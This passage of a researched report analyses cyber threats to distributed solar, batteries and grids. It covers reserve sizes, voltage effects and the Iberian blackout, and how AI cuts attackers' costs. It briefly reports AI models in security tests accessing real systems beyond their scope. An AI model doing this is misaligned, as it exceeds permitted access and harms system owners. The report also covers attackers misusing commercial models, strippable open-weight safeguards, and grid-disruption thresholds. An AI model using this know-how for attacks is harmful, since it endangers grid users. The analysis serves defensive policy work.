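| A cap on capacity per controller | Separate servers, accounts and procedures for each group of devices | One software flaw can still affect every group |

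Full local control would be the hardest option to get accepted, because both households and grid operators benefit from remote control. In the Australian figures cited earlier, households in a virtual power plant paid A$106 less per quarter than others with solar and a battery. Grid operators need remote control to reduce solar output when supply exceeds demand. The gateway keeps that ability and puts a supervised company in charge of it. According to DNV, South Australia's distribution company already requires its own communications gateway at sites with their own generation. Germany is building something similar around its smart meters, but it has more than 800 municipal utilities. DNV thinks many of them are too small to manage the work and suggests that aggregators could do it instead.

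Regional hosting is already common. India has required it since 2025 for inverters that benefit from its rooftop subsidy scheme, and DNV reports that leading manufacturers generally keep European data in Europe or in other places with strong legal protection. Regional hosting makes the servers easier for courts and regulators to reach, but it does little to protect against a malicious update that a manufacturer's own programmers write elsewhere.

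Capping the capacity that any single control system can reach deals most directly with concentration. DNV recommends such a cap but gives no figure. It observes that conventional power plants rarely exceed 1.5 GW and that companies with several plants control each one separately, so engineers have never had to plan for one control system that could switch off 80 GW. If regulators set the cap at 1.5 GW, Huawei would need more than 50 isolated systems for its European inverters, and Fronius would need eight. A stolen administrator account would then give an attacker control of one group of inverters instead of the whole fleet.

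The systems would still run the same software, so a flaw in one would probably exist in all of them. DNV wants them to have no common causes of failure, but a manufacturer could hardly write 50 different versions of its software. Sending updates in batches is more practical and gives staff time to stop a bad one, but it delays urgent security fixes for the last batch. DNV also suggests adding random delays to some commands so that a fleet can't switch off all at once. This could help a good deal at little cost because sudden losses are the most dangerous, though a battery that responds slowly is less useful to a grid operator in an emergency.

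A hacker with a stolen password might find caps and delays hard to get around, but a manufacturer cooperating with a government could remove them by rewriting its own software. To guard against that, someone else has to enforce the limits, for instance through the gateway or through protected inverter hardware that updates can't alter.

### Aggregators and power plants as targets

An attacker who took over a large plant's control room would control about 1,000 MW. The power an attacker could control through an aggregator depends on how many customers it has. If each of the 10,000 home batteries in the earlier example were rated at 5 kW, together they would supply only 50 MW, or shift the balance by 100 MW if they switched from charging to discharging. A shift as large as the loss of a 1,000 MW plant would take about 100,000 batteries.

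Large aggregators also have some of the same legal duties as power plants. DNV considers those with significant capacity a relatively small risk for this reason, and groups them with grid operators. Small aggregators can fall below the size at which the rules begin (104 MW in Germany), and the rules mostly don't cover manufacturers of any size. A manufacturer can also do more than an aggregator because it can replace an inverter's software, and the new software stays in place after an attacker has gone. Aggregators usually send commands to charge, discharge or change output, and the effects of these commands can end when someone cuts the connection.

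The biggest difference is that a plant has staff on site who can reset the controls, as they did at the smaller Polish heat plant. An aggregator's staff may monitor their devices just as closely, but the devices are in customers' garages. When the US standards institute NIST tested five home inverters, only one could keep a record of security events and only one could restore its settings from a backup. If malicious software infected the four that couldn't restore their settings, a technician would have to visit each house and set the inverter up again, often without a record of its original settings.

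## How much lost or misused capacity it takes to disturb a grid

Grid operators in continental Europe hold enough fast reserve to replace a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. Disturbing voltage can take much less capacity, depending on the location and the state of the grid at the time.

### Reserves and the largest expected loss

Grid operators keep enough reserve power to cover the largest loss they expect at one time. On the continental European grid, which stretches from Portugal to Poland, this "reference incident" is a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of either generation or demand. The figure appears in the official method for setting the reserve, *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), published by the Italian regulator ARERA. The EU's energy regulation agency explained at a December 2025 meeting that the rules require enough reserve to cover the loss of two nuclear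 units (ENTSO-E, *35th System Operation European Stakeholder Committee (SO ESC)*, 2025).

| Equipment | Change in power from each | Number that make 3,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear unit | 1,500 MW | 2 |
| Other large plant | 1,000 MW | 3 |
| Solar farm, in full sun | 40 MW | 75 |
| Rooftop solar system, in full sun | 5 kW | 600,000 |
| Home battery that switches from discharging to charging | 10 kW | 300,000 |

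The 30 Polish farms, at the reported 1.2 GW, equal 40 percent of the 3,000 MW reserve. Attackers would struggle to reach the full 3,000 MW if they relied on devices exposed directly to the internet. If every exposed solar host averaged 72 kW, as on Oahu, they would need about 42,000 of them on the continental grid, and Raymaker and colleagues found only 66,379 worldwide. Attackers could reach many times that capacity through a large manufacturer's cloud.

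Several kinds of reserve act in turn, according to ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*. Containment reserve, which operators size at 3,000 MW, responds automatically within seconds and stops the frequency from falling further. Restoration reserves then bring the frequency back to 50 Hz, and the slowest take up to 15 minutes. This frees the containment reserve for the next failure, so a grid can survive two losses of 2,000 MW an hour apart more easily than one loss of 4,000 MW.

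The official documents for the continental European grid give its containment reserve as 3,000 MW, but some researchers use a higher figure. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (Hui, Karumba and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that put Europe's reserve at 4,500 MW. Forescout's 4.5 GW threshold may come from the same estimate.

Exceeding the reserve doesn't cause a blackout by itself. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) explains that fast containment reserves work within 0.2 Hz of the normal 50 Hz, and that emergency measures take over outside that range. Relays start cutting off customers at around 49 Hz. However, the full reserve isn't always available. On 1 December 2025, ordinary changes in market schedules pulled the frequency down by 0.117 Hz. Containment reserves respond in proportion to the deviation, so a dip of that size briefly uses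 more than half of them.

The method for setting the reserve changed in December 2025. Operators now start at 3,000 MW and simulate at least 200 years of operation, with random equipment failures and market fluctuations. If the reserve proves insufficient more than once in 20 years, they add 100 MW and run the simulation again. The regulator said the new method is meant to raise the reserve.

A cyberattack doesn't fit this method well. The simulation draws its failures at random from a list of grid equipment, which doesn't cover a manufacturer's cloud, and an attacker doesn't choose a moment at random. At the December meeting, representatives of turbine makers and power plant operators raised a related problem. They said grids now sometimes lose renewable generation in steps over a few minutes, in larger amounts than before. One of them complained that the method ignores such events, and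 the chair replied that the next revision of the EU's rules should consider them.

### Inertia and the speed of the fall

Until reserves act, the energy stored in spinning generators covers the gap. A textbook relation gives the speed at which frequency starts to fall after a sudden loss:

rate of fall = lost power × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

Suppose a 1,000 MW plant fails on a 50 Hz grid whose generators store 100,000 megawatt-seconds (MW·s) of kinetic energy. The frequency starts to fall at 1,000 × 50 ÷ (2 × 100,000), or 0.25 Hz per second. The formula includes the 2 because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a generator that slows by 1 percent loses about 2 percent of its kinetic energy. With half the stored energy, the frequency starts to fall twice as fast, at 0.5 Hz per second.

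If nothing else responded, the frequency in this example would reach 49 Hz in four seconds, or in two seconds with half the inertia. In practice, reserves slow the fall well before then. Inertia determines how long the reserves have to respond, and their size determines whether they can stop the fall.

The effect on grid frequency depends on how much power is lost and how quickly, regardless of the size or ownership of the equipment that fails. If 200,000 rooftop systems of 5 kW switch off together, the effect is about the same as when a 1,000 MW plant fails. If they switch off over ten minutes, the effect is much milder.

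Decentralizing can still make the grid's frequency fall faster after a loss of capacity. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotating parts, so a grid that runs on them instead of conventional plants stores less kinetic energy. Some inverters can partly make up for this by changing their output within a fraction of a second, an ability called synthetic inertia.

Low inertia is most dangerous when a grid breaks apart, because a region that separates from its neighbors loses its imports and the support of their generators at the same moment. ENTSO-E's *Updated frequency stability analysis in long term scenarios* (2023) examines how such splits would affect a future European grid with little inertia.

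### The dispute over hijacked appliances

Before researchers studied hijacked inverters, they argued over whether attackers could black out a grid by switching household appliances on and off. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) predicted that a botnet of devices such as air conditioners and water heaters could cause a blackout this way.

*Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) describes two ways a botnet could cause outages by suddenly raising demand. A sudden rise in demand lowers the grid's frequency, just as a loss of generation does. If the frequency falls far enough, generators disconnect automatically and a blackout follows within seconds. After a smaller rise, the generators meet the extra demand, but the added power may overload some transmission lines. When those lines fail, their power shifts to other lines and may overload them too. The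 paper recommends keeping enough inertia and spare generating capacity to withstand the initial change in frequency.

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick answered with *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy* (2019), which found that the protections grids already have would prevent most of the predicted blackouts. The most important is automatic load shedding, in which relays cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) accepts that load shedding can prevent a large blackout, but notes that an attack could still split the grid or force operators to cut off customers.

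Later researchers looked for conditions in which the protections might not be enough. The 2020 paper distinguishes a single change in demand from repeated changes that follow the grid's own fluctuations. Repeated changes of this kind could destabilize the controls that hold frequency steady, but would require much more capable attackers. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids under COVID-19 Low-Inertia Conditions* (2022) considers the low-inertia grids of the pandemic, where a given change in demand moves the frequency faster.

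In their review of this research, Raymaker and colleagues conclude that hijacked appliances can destabilize a grid even when its standard protections work. They cite Huang, Cardenas and Baldick in support, though that paper's finding on partial outages supports the conclusion better than its finding on blackouts does. Cardenas later studied both attacks and defenses in a 2022 paper with Shekari and Beyah.

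Recent studies examine equipment that can affect a grid more than an air conditioner can. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) simulates the misuse of batteries and heat pumps, which grid operators increasingly use to keep supply and demand in balance. If attackers took over these devices, operators would lose some of their means of responding just as the disturbance began. Hui and colleagues use Australian market data and model both inertia and the reserves that operators hold for sudden failures. They point out that an earlier study of South Australia left out both.

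These results all come from simulations, and they depend heavily on which protections each model includes. The 2018 prediction and the 2019 reply conflict less than they seem to, because an attack too weak to black out a whole grid could still leave many people without power.

### What exposed solar could do on Oahu

Raymaker and colleagues studied inverters instead of appliances. They modeled what an attacker could do to Oahu's grid by changing the real and reactive power of the island's exposed solar systems. Those systems have a capacity of 41.1 MW, less than 4 percent of the model's peak demand of 1,100 MW.

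A grid of this size should be able to handle simply losing 41.1 MW. The model includes another 167.4 MW of solar, whose output already varies with the clouds. The study examines what would happen if an attacker instead used the inverters to push voltages and power flows in the wrong direction.

Engineers usually express voltage as a fraction of its intended, or nominal, value. In this model, anything from 0.90 to 1.10 is acceptable. The researchers calculated the worst voltage an attacker could cause at each of the 37 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect to the transmission network. The worst case was below 0.90 at every bus and below 0.80 at 18 of them, and the lowest value was 0.73. The paper's summary understates this result by describing the same 18 buses as more than 10 percent below nominal. At voltages this low, many motors draw more current, overheat and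 wear out sooner.

High voltage was a much smaller problem. Only four buses could go above 1.10, and none above 1.11. An attacker could also overload 6 of the 89 transmission lines by up to 12 percent. Operators might have a few minutes to correct an overload of that size before having to disconnect the line.

The effects shrank when the attacker controlled less of the exposed capacity. The researchers tested shares in steps of ten percentage points, and no bus voltage fell below 0.90 until the attacker controlled 40 percent, or about 16 MW. At 30 percent, the attacker could already overload four lines. Protecting two-thirds of the exposed capacity might therefore prevent the low voltages but not every overload.

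These are upper limits that a real attack would be unlikely to reach, because the researchers assume that the attacker controls all the chosen inverters at once and knows the grid well. Each worst case is a separate calculation, so an attacker could not produce all 18 of the lowest voltages together. The model also leaves out protective equipment, such as relays that disconnect customers when voltage is low. The researchers caution that these relays might work less well against a deliberate attack, because engineers designed them for natural disturbances.

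Other omissions could make the danger look smaller than it is. The model covers only the steady state, after the grid has settled, so it can't show whether the grid would survive the first few seconds after a disturbance. It also counts only devices directly exposed to the internet, not those an attacker might reach through a manufacturer's cloud.

The study is good evidence that a small amount of misused capacity can disturb a grid more than its share of supply suggests. It is weaker evidence that such an attack would cause a blackout, because the model shows voltages and lines outside their limits rather than customers losing power. The grid is also synthetic, built to resemble Oahu's, and the result is surprising enough that it needs repeating on other models.

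### The Iberian blackout

Voltage problems can also bring down a much larger grid. On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. The Spanish government's investigators ruled out a cyberattack after checking data from the grid operator, control centers and power plants, according to Enlit World.

In March 2026, a panel of 49 European experts published its final report on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describe the blackout as the first in Europe caused by overvoltage. The timeline below follows *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's detailed account of the report.

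| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar units reduced output or disconnected, removing 208 MW, and net demand on distribution lines rose by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnected near Badajoz |
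| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnected in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected, and the grid collapsed |

In the half hour before this, power flows had swung across the European grid. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures raised the voltage because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltage. On sunny days, distributed solar adds to the problem by supplying local demand, which leaves less power flowing on the transmission network, as UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains.

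Most of the renewable plants were absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. Their settings tied how much they absorbed to their real power output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, so the voltage rose and made other plants more likely to disconnect.

The grid had little margin to stop the voltage from rising too far. Most of Europe keeps lines of this kind at or below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and some generators were allowed to disconnect above that same level. Others disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Staff had to manually switch on the equipment that absorbs reactive power, and at 12:32 about 42 percent of its capacity was still disconnected.

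The grid lost about 2.5 GW of generation in roughly 78 seconds. Continental Europe's reserve can replace 3 GW, but it was designed for a shortage of power, not for excessive voltage. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. Cutting off customers helps when there is too little generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. The experts' simulations showed that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

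According to a section of the final report on the blackout, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain was over 1.1 times nominal for only 16 seconds, too short to meet the official definition of a voltage violation, which requires more than 30 seconds.

The same grid had coped much better with a shortage on 24 July 2021. Lines between France and Spain disconnected, probably because of smoke from a forest fire, and the peninsula separated from the rest of Europe. Load shedding stabilized the peninsula's grid. Operators reconnected the two grids after 37 minutes and had restored supply to all customers about two hours after the separation, according to ENTSO-E's *Outage of French-Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021* (2021).

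Raymaker and colleagues suggest that losing more than a gigawatt in Poland at peak demand could have caused failures like those in Spain and Portugal. The comparison is weak because a gigawatt is well within the continental reserve, and voltage problems caused Spain's grid to fail. The Iberian case better supports DNV's worry that many inverters changing their reactive power at once could make other generators disconnect.

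The evidence doesn't show that decentralized generation caused the blackout. Most of the generation lost in the three main disconnections was at larger wind and solar plants, and several large conventional generators had failed to control voltage as the rules required. Rooftop systems contributed, but the experts couldn't determine how much because, pv magazine reports, distribution operators had no production data for generators below 1 MW. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed rooftop systems switching off as voltage rose, and Power Magazine calls the role of small generators "massive." But rooftop systems can account for at most 317 MW of the early losses, and some of that may have been a real rise in demand.

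Inverters could even have helped steady Spain's voltage by adjusting reactive power, the same ability that makes hijacked inverters dangerous on Oahu. But Spanish rules didn't require renewable plants to use it. UKERC says the grid operator had already identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, stressed in its report that the events went far beyond the standard planning rule, which requires a grid to survive the failure of any single component (Red Eléctrica (2025)). The company has an interest in this explanation, since the Spanish government blamed some of its decisions. But the rule's limits also matter for cyberattacks, because an attack on a shared controller can make thousands of components fail together, and a grid that meets the rule may not survive that.

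### Why small and weakly connected grids differ

A small grid has less inertia and less reserve, so the same loss disturbs it more. Take a hypothetical island grid that runs at 60 Hz and stores 4,000 MW·s of kinetic energy. If it loses 100 MW, which 20,000 rooftop systems could supply in full sun, its frequency starts to fall at 0.75 Hz per second. On the larger grid in the earlier example, which stores 100,000 MW·s, the same loss would make the frequency start to fall at only 0.025 Hz per second, one-thirtieth as fast.

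Even a fairly large electrical island can run short of reserves. Great Britain's grid has no alternating-current connection to the continent, so it needs its own inertia and reserves. In August 2019, generation losses there exceeded the reserve, and automatic load shedding cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour while the rest of the grid stayed on.

A large grid can support an area only while the two are connected. On 4 July 2025, an overloaded line in the Czech Republic disconnected, and then the area's two remaining links to the grid failed. Demand in the separated area exceeded generation by so much that load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed immediately (ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026)). The 3,000 MW of reserve elsewhere in Europe could not reach customers there.

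Voltage is a local problem even when a grid stays connected to its neighbors. North Macedonia had a blackout three weeks after the Iberian one. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the operator had been running the transmission network above the 420 kV limit, and that the high voltage disconnected every transformer linking the 400 kV lines to the 110 kV network below. Reactive power doesn't travel far, so generators in Germany or France can do little for voltage in the Balkans.

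A big grid does limit how far such failures spread. The Iberian blackout briefly affected a small part of southwestern France, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) records no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe.

Attackers would probably need to control a large manufacturer's fleet or several big aggregators to exhaust continental Europe's reserve. On an island, or in an area with few lines to its neighbors, a small aggregator or a few hundred poorly secured commercial systems might be enough to disturb the grid. Limits on remote control would have to reflect that difference. If regulators capped each control system at 1.5 GW, a single break-in would use up at most half of continental Europe's reserve, but 1.5 GW is more than Oahu's peak demand.

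## What AI changes for attackers and defenders of many small sites

Small, scattered sites used to have some protection even when their security was poor, because breaking into each one took skilled work and few groups had enough skilled people to attack hundreds. The YES! Magazine essay relied on this when it argued that disrupting a network of small systems would take too many agents. If an AI model can do much of that work, the protection weakens even if nobody discovers a new kind of flaw.

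### What each additional site costs

Attackers pay some of the cost of a campaign once, and the rest again at every site:

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per site × number of sites)

The fixed work is learning how a type of equipment works and preparing a method. The work per site is getting in, figuring out how this site differs from the last one, and keeping access until the day of the attack. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical sets of targets, each totaling 1,000 MW. All amounts of work are invented and given in working days. The last two columns assume that AI cuts the work per site by 90 percent and leaves the fixed work unchanged.

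| Target | Fixed cost | Cost per site without AI | Total without AI | Cost per site with AI | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large plant | 50 | 100 | 150 | 10 | 60 |
| 25 solar farms | 50 | 10 | 300 | 1 | 75 |
| 200,000 rooftop systems | 50 | 0.1 | 20,050 | 0.01 | 2,050 |

Without AI, the solar farms take twice as much work to attack as the large plant, but with AI they take only a quarter more. The rooftops still take by far the most work, about nine person-years, down from about 90 without AI. The formula counts a manufacturer's cloud as a single site, however many inverters it controls, so reducing the work per site makes much less difference there.

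If AI reduces the work by the same proportion everywhere, attacking the farms never takes less work than attacking the plant. Attacking the farms would take less work if AI helped less at the plant, perhaps because staff there respond to what the attacker does. If the work at the plant still took 40 days, attacking it would take 90 days in total, compared with 75 for the farms. But AI might help most at the plant, because attackers need the most skilled labor where equipment is unusual, as at the smaller Polish heat plant.

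The argument also assumes that a shortage of labor was holding attackers back, which may not be true for sites that are similar to one another. The group in Poland hit at least 30 farms in one day using automation that investigators don't attribute to AI. Governments can also hire more hackers. They may be restrained by fear of retaliation, which AI doesn't directly reduce.

There is better evidence that the price of an attempt has fallen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had several models attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network. It estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that would cost $2,000. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one attempt cost roughly $85 with either of two Anthropic Claude models, $46 with the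 Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Those prices are per attempt, though, and the cheap attempts fell well short of completing the attack's 32 steps. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, even though the simulated network had no defenders. An attacker can afford many failures at $1.19 a try, but repeated attempts help only if one eventually succeeds.

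Security specialists disagree somewhat about whether AI reduces the one-time work of preparing an attack or the work of attacking each site. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, stresses preparation. In an interview for *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin 2026), he said attackers might once have needed to obtain a specialized device or study its manuals before they could target it. Making that easier also helps attacks on large plants, so it doesn't count against decentralizing in particular. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attackers' AI tools search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run at scale (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Tools like these reduce the work at each site, which does favor attacks on many small targets.

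### The chance of being noticed

Attackers who enter more sites have more chances of getting caught. If each site has a chance *p* of noticing them, and the sites are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* sites notices is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If attackers have a 1 percent chance of being noticed at each site they enter, they have a 26 percent chance of being noticed at least once across 30 sites and a 95 percent chance across 300. Cheaper labor doesn't change these odds, so a campaign against hundreds of sites might be affordable and still fail.

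However, a 1 percent chance of detection per site is probably too high for sites that nobody watches. At 0.1 percent, attackers who enter 300 sites have a 26 percent chance of being detected, and at 0.01 percent they have a 3 percent chance. We can't tell from the Polish case which figure is more accurate. Even at 1 percent per site, attackers would enter 30 farms undetected about three times in four.

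The sites may not be independent either. One company might monitor all 300 with the same software. If the software misses the intrusion at the first site, it will probably miss it at the others, and the attackers' overall risk of detection stays close to 1 percent. But if the company catches an intrusion, it can immediately look for the same signs at the other 299 sites, while separate owners would first have to tell each other.

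Someone who notices a problem also has to recognize it as an attack in time to warn others, and staff at the smaller Polish heat plant failed to do so. AI leaves less time for this because it speeds up the attacker's decisions, which the FBI lists as a sign that an AI agent is involved.

The NCSC says today's AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. But Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin says in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts. The two views are compatible if the networks differ. Noisy activity reveals an attacker only where somebody is monitoring, and households don't monitor their inverters.

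Inverters could do some of the monitoring themselves. Charalambos Konstantinou, who studies inverter security at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, has developed a way for an inverter to check whether its built-in software is behaving normally. In pv magazine's *Solar inverters can detect cyberattacks but no one sees the signal* (2026), he reports that early work reached 97 percent accuracy on a commercial solar microinverter and a later version 100 percent. A fleet would need accuracy close to the later result, because a 3 percent error rate across 200,000 inverters would mean 6,000 wrong results every time they all ran the check.

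Konstantinou thinks the bigger obstacle is that current communication standards provide no way to report the result of such a check. An inverter could therefore detect tampering without its owner ever finding out. Until the standards change, better detection inside the device does little to raise the chance that someone notices the tampering.

### From controlling devices to disturbing a grid

Attackers who get into many sites unnoticed still need to know how to disrupt the grid from them. The attackers in Poland left generation running, perhaps because they lacked that knowledge. To use up continental Europe's reserve, attackers would have to switch off dozens of solar farms at the same time, in full sun. Easier break-ins help attackers get into enough farms, but attackers would still have to coordinate the shutdown and wait for the right weather.

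Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that know-how has been the main barrier to physical damage, because it takes years of working in an industry to acquire. It also describes an attack in which AI began to supply some of that know-how. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government bodies, including Monterrey's water utility, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. The attacker was looking for data to steal until the utility's network turned out to have a link to operational technology (OT). Claude identified the link as valuable, and an attempt to breach the OT side followed.

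Without AI, this attacker might have taken the data and left. This change is worrying for small energy sites, because many intruders who reach them are also after something else, like the hackers who used Japanese solar monitors to steal from bank accounts. But the Monterrey case is evidence only that AI can help an attacker recognize that a piece of equipment matters, which is much easier than knowing how to disturb a grid with it.

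Local disturbances require control of less capacity than wider ones, and perhaps less knowledge. Konstantinou says that taking over one inverter might do some economic harm or affect power quality nearby. Attackers who control 5 to 10 percent of the capacity on a feeder, the distribution line that serves a neighborhood, may push voltage outside its limits. On a hypothetical 10 MW feeder, that would be 100 to 200 rooftop systems of 5 kW. The US standards institute NIST similarly expects little effect from one badly configured inverter but possible trouble from many.

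The know-how an attack requires is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon let amateurs black out a continent, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could cause voltage problems in a town.

### AI in reported attacks

No public case shows attackers using AI against distributed energy resources (DERs). Most evidence of attackers using AI comes from office networks and web services, with a smaller amount from industrial controllers.

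The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because investigators can't always tell when an attacker has used AI, and owners of small sites often don't investigate.

The evidence from office networks is strong, because several government agencies report the same change. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the low cost of these attacks partly to cheap, capable models that anyone can download and partly to illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is little reassurance for small energy sites, which are among the least likely to follow good practice.

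Attacks rose later than some officials expected. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June but that attacks had not risen to match. British officials still saw no matching rise at the start of November, but the NCSC announced one three weeks later.

On 5 December, the FBI warned of campaigns that had been targeting organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order told federal agencies to call AI that. The FBI describes the attacks as "largely automated" but doesn't say how much people direct them, so a person could still be choosing the targets and approving important steps.

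News coverage has gone further than the FBI. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, writes that the tools automate every step, whereas the FBI said they streamline "multiple phases." The phrase "limited human involvement" in Skinner (2026), *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, is also a paraphrase. The FBI named no victims. It described steps from exploring a network to stealing data but didn't mention sabotage.

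According to Skinner's article, an FBI notice from November listed energy among ten industries that attackers had targeted with one AI tool. Skinner also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some at critical infrastructure organizations. Neither agency said whether any power equipment was involved.

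### Industrial controllers and the American water attacks

The official evidence closest to power equipment is an August 2026 joint advisory from five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA). *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common family of programmable logic controllers in the United States. The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. An NSA press release (2026) lists energy generation and distribution among the targeted sectors.

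The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring and preparing so they could disrupt operations later. This is good evidence that attackers have used AI to write code for industrial equipment, but the agencies reported no damage from it.

The advisory came out during a wave of attacks on American water systems. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted in July, in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The headline overstates this slightly, because one utility can have several systems. Most of the systems were small controllers with their own mobile connections. Attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

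Sabin reported in August that the kind of device in the advisory played a key role in the water attacks. But the agencies did not say that anyone used the AI-generated scripts on a water system, so it is unclear whether AI contributed. Mueller had medium confidence that the same group was behind the water attacks and the shutdown of the small British generator.

Water systems are a useful comparison because they too are small, numerous and short of security staff. Attackers reached more than 100 in a month, so having many sites did not offer much protection. The effects stayed small, which supports the objection that controlling a system doesn't guarantee disruption. This is less reassuring for electricity, because the effects of disrupting solar systems on the same grid add up. Towns mostly have separate water systems, so a pressure drop in one doesn't make a failure in the next more likely.

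*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA responded with guidance on how utilities can find their own exposed equipment before attackers do. Owners can't protect a controller they don't know is online, and the same is true of many inverters.

### Tests of what models can do

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan how to reach specific objectives. According to Sabin's October article, the company ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts.

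Other results were much lower. Three models that Frenos also considered frontier models, meaning among the most capable available, succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts. The best open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, succeeded in 36.2 percent, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2 percent. Some of the low scores might reflect models refusing to help rather than failing, but outsiders can't check because Frenos didn't name the models.

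If attempts are independent, a 36 percent success rate gives an attacker about a 74 percent chance of getting at least one good plan in three tries. The attacker would still need to recognize the good plan, and a beginner might not.

Frenos measured attack plans, not actual intrusions. Real sites have equipment that doesn't match its documentation, and staff who may react. Frenos's technology chief, Harry Thomas, thinks the results may be too low because the researchers used a fairly simple setup and the models could do better with better tools, but his company benefits from concern about industrial attacks.

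According to Martin's September article, some models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI unintentionally got into real systems during security tests last summer. They usually used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials. These incidents provide little evidence about industrial equipment, but they show that a model can exploit simple mistakes outside a simulation, and such mistakes are common at small sites.

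In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's NCSC warns that the country will face AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. In December the agency published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Restricted access and open-weight models

Companies that keep their models on their own servers can choose who gets access, watch for misuse, block suspicious requests and ban users. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could secure their software before others had similar abilities. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organization Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Also in June, Anthropic released a model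 of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Safeguards on commercial models don't stop every attacker. The Monterrey attacker used models from two large American companies. People who buy resold access can use someone else's account, which makes bans less effective. Anthropic says it can currently recognize the most dangerous users largely by the techniques they ask about. It expects this to get harder as more attackers build software around a model to link the stages of an attack, because each request may then look ordinary.

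Most of these controls disappear permanently once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. In its tests, the safeguards of recent open-weight models posed little obstacle.

Restricted access therefore gives defenders more time. AISI estimated this summer that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyberattack tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that gap had held, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against assuming this because its comparison covered closed models only up to February, before the jump in April. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported that open models could soon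 reach a similar level.

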